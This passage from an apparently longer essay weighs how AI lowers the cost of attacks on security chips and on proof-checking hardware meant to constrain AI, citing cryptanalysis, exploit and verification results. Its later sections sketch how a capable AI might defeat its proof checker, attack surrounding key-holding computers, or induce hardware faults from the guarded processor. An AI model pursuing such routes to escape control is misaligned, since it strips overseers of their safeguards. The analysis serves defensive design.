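| RP2350 A4 | Deciding which bits to change and where to look | About 55 hours of camera exposures, then laser scans |
| Tarnovsky's TPM attack | Planning a route through the chip | Ion beam and needle work; many ruined chips |

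AI would help most with the attacks at the top of the table and would save less on an invasive attack. The middle estimate for extracting one key was $2.3 million, of which $1.8 million paid for specialists. If half of the specialists' time were spent thinking, and an AI did that thinking for a tenth of the price, the total would fall to about $1.5 million. Even if the thinking were free, the attack would cost $1.4 million.

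### What AI has already made cheaper

Finding weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms requires little besides thinking. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, then an unreleased model, attacked HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) says HAWK's designers included researchers at Leiden and at the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for an American standard.

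HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians already knew that finding a certain symmetry in the lattice efficiently would help an attacker, but they didn't know whether anyone could do this for HAWK's lattice. Two copies of the model worked on the idea. One rejected it too early, but the other found a way to use it, and they exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked.

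For a small version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but would have to double in size to regain their intended security. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The operator was trained in theoretical computer science, had no special expertise in lattices, and mostly gave advice on organising the project.

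The same money would pay a specialist earning $300,000 a year for four months. The AI's advantage was therefore that it worked faster and its operator didn't need to be a specialist. Both would help an attacker who cannot recruit the few people with the right skills.

The model also sped up an attack on a weakened form of AES, which uses 7 of the usual 10 rounds, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack doesn't threaten real devices, because it assumes that someone can obtain 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions of chosen inputs. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, calls the HAWK and AES results "very different in quality". The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. An attacker trying to recover a key can check the result more easily, by testing whether the key works.

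In the discussion with Dickson, Omohundro notes that cryptographers add unproven assumptions to their axioms, and that a false assumption can undo every guarantee that relies on it. For example, a proof-checking device that verified HAWK signatures could have had a flawless proof and still lost much of its security in those 60 hours.

AI has also become good at breaking software. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports five attacks by another unreleased model, most of them against browsers and operating systems. One takes over a Linux computer without its user clicking on anything. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) says the reported flaws have since been patched.

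In the attack most relevant here, Claude extracted files from a locked Pixel 9 in a controlled test, according to *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026). Anthropic calls this a lock-screen bypass, which is different from reading a key out of a security chip, but attackers have often got what they wanted by bypassing the chip.

Many of the flaws in this history were logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its designers' unwritten rules without crashing. The bank modules that accepted mismatched key halves had one, and so did Coldcard's firmware. Ordinary automated tools rarely detect such bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. However, several models missed the Coldcard flaw even after the thefts.

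### Side channels, faults and photographs of chips

The evidence on physical attacks is thinner. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, says that AI agents reduce the expertise and cost that side-channel attacks require. It describes AgentSCA, which Yaman proposed in 2023, as the first use of a language-model agent for physical side channels. The model reads a description of the hardware, writes a program to probe it, and uses statistical results from each test to improve the program. AgentSCA's age makes it a poor guide to what current models can do.

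*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) proposes agents that discover leaks as well as analyse them. According to the paper, researchers had not yet studied this systematically as of May 2026. Neural networks that analyse traces are better established, as the attacks on masked chips showed. They would suit the pattern matching that Roche did by hand for EUCLEAK.

Better image recognition would speed up chip mapping, but somebody would still have to strip and photograph each layer. An AI could also suggest where to aim fault injection and learn from the results, but it would still need to test each suggestion on a chip, and some tests would ruin the chip.

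### An AI with only digital access

An AI's options depend heavily on its access. Of the 17 attacks in the cost table, five needed no physical contact with the device. In those five, attackers computed secrets from public information, measured how long signing took, or misused commands and settings. An AI with only a network connection could attempt some of these, but for others it would first need an insider's login or control of the host computer. It might also find new attacks of this kind faster than people do.

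A highly capable AI would have few ways to attack a proof checker that runs on its own chip, accepts one narrow command and takes constant time to sign. But the checker has to read proofs that the AI wrote, and a mistake in how it reads them could let the AI defeat it, which is a good reason to keep the checker to a few hundred lines of code. The AI might find it easier to attack the computers around the checker, especially those that hold the signing keys or distribute updates.

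### An AI with human or robotic help

With human help, an AI could direct a physical attack, for example by instructing the operator of a rented ion beam machine. NCC Group's unfinished attempt to repeat EUCLEAK shows that instructions may not be enough. An AI might have diagnosed some of the team's equipment problems sooner, but it could not have supplied the commercial probes the team lacked.

Robots would help more with repeating an attack than with preparing the chip. Machines already do much of the repetitive work, such as triggering the millions of runs behind the Xbox One attack, which nobody could do by hand. Thinning silicon without cracking it is harder to automate, and robots would not shorten an 11-hour camera exposure. The most capable attacker would probably be a state that combined AI with its existing laboratories and staff. It might finish a project in months that would otherwise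 take years, at a cost it could already afford.

### An AI running on the guarded machine

An AI may also run on the processor that the device is supposed to control. It can then affect the hardware without a laboratory, because its computations change the chip's memory traffic and power use. Plundervolt caused faults through software, but it required control of the operating system, which a designer can deny an AI. Rowhammer requires only ordinary access to memory, which every program must have.

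Tegmark and Omohundro would let such a processor run only programs that come with proofs, and a rule could forbid the memory patterns that cause known faults. But they expect that the proven programs will generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify easily, and today's most capable AI models are neural networks. Until someone can translate them into verifiable code, the processor could require proofs only of simpler properties, such as which memory a program may use. Training poses the same problem, because developers have to run a new network before anyone can prove much about it.

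This is probably the hardest case for the proposal. The separate chip that checks proofs might be secure, but the part of the processor that enforces its decisions would share circuits with the AI.

### What defenders gain

AI has made proofs about software much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines and show that the programs make no memory errors on any input up to 64 megabytes. A typical program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

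A maker of security modules could use such proofs to rule out the memory errors that let Campana and Bédrune take over a module remotely. The proofs would not have caught Coldcard's weak seeds, which involved no memory error. They also would not stop a voltage glitch, because a proof about compiled code assumes that the processor carries out each instruction correctly.

AI has also made reviewing code easier. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, later used a newer model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version. Developers now struggle to repair flaws as fast as AI finds them.

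AI could also improve masking. An AI that can write hundreds of thousands of lines of proof for a compiled program might also write a proof for a complete masked cipher, which is too large for existing tools to verify exactly, though this extrapolates from software. Designers would still have to measure the noise on the finished chip, because masking's protection depends on that noise. AI agents that search for leaks could also test prototypes before production starts.

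That timing matters because a maker often cannot correct a chip after selling it. Attackers can try the same chip again with every new AI model, and the models are improving quickly. Anthropic says that in one year language models went from being unable to analyse the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. Microsoft's unchangeable start-up program withstood human attackers for over twelve years, but a device sold today may not last that long. Makers therefore have most to gain from using AI before production to look for flaws in the parts they can never update, and from designing chips so that the signature scheme can be replaced later.
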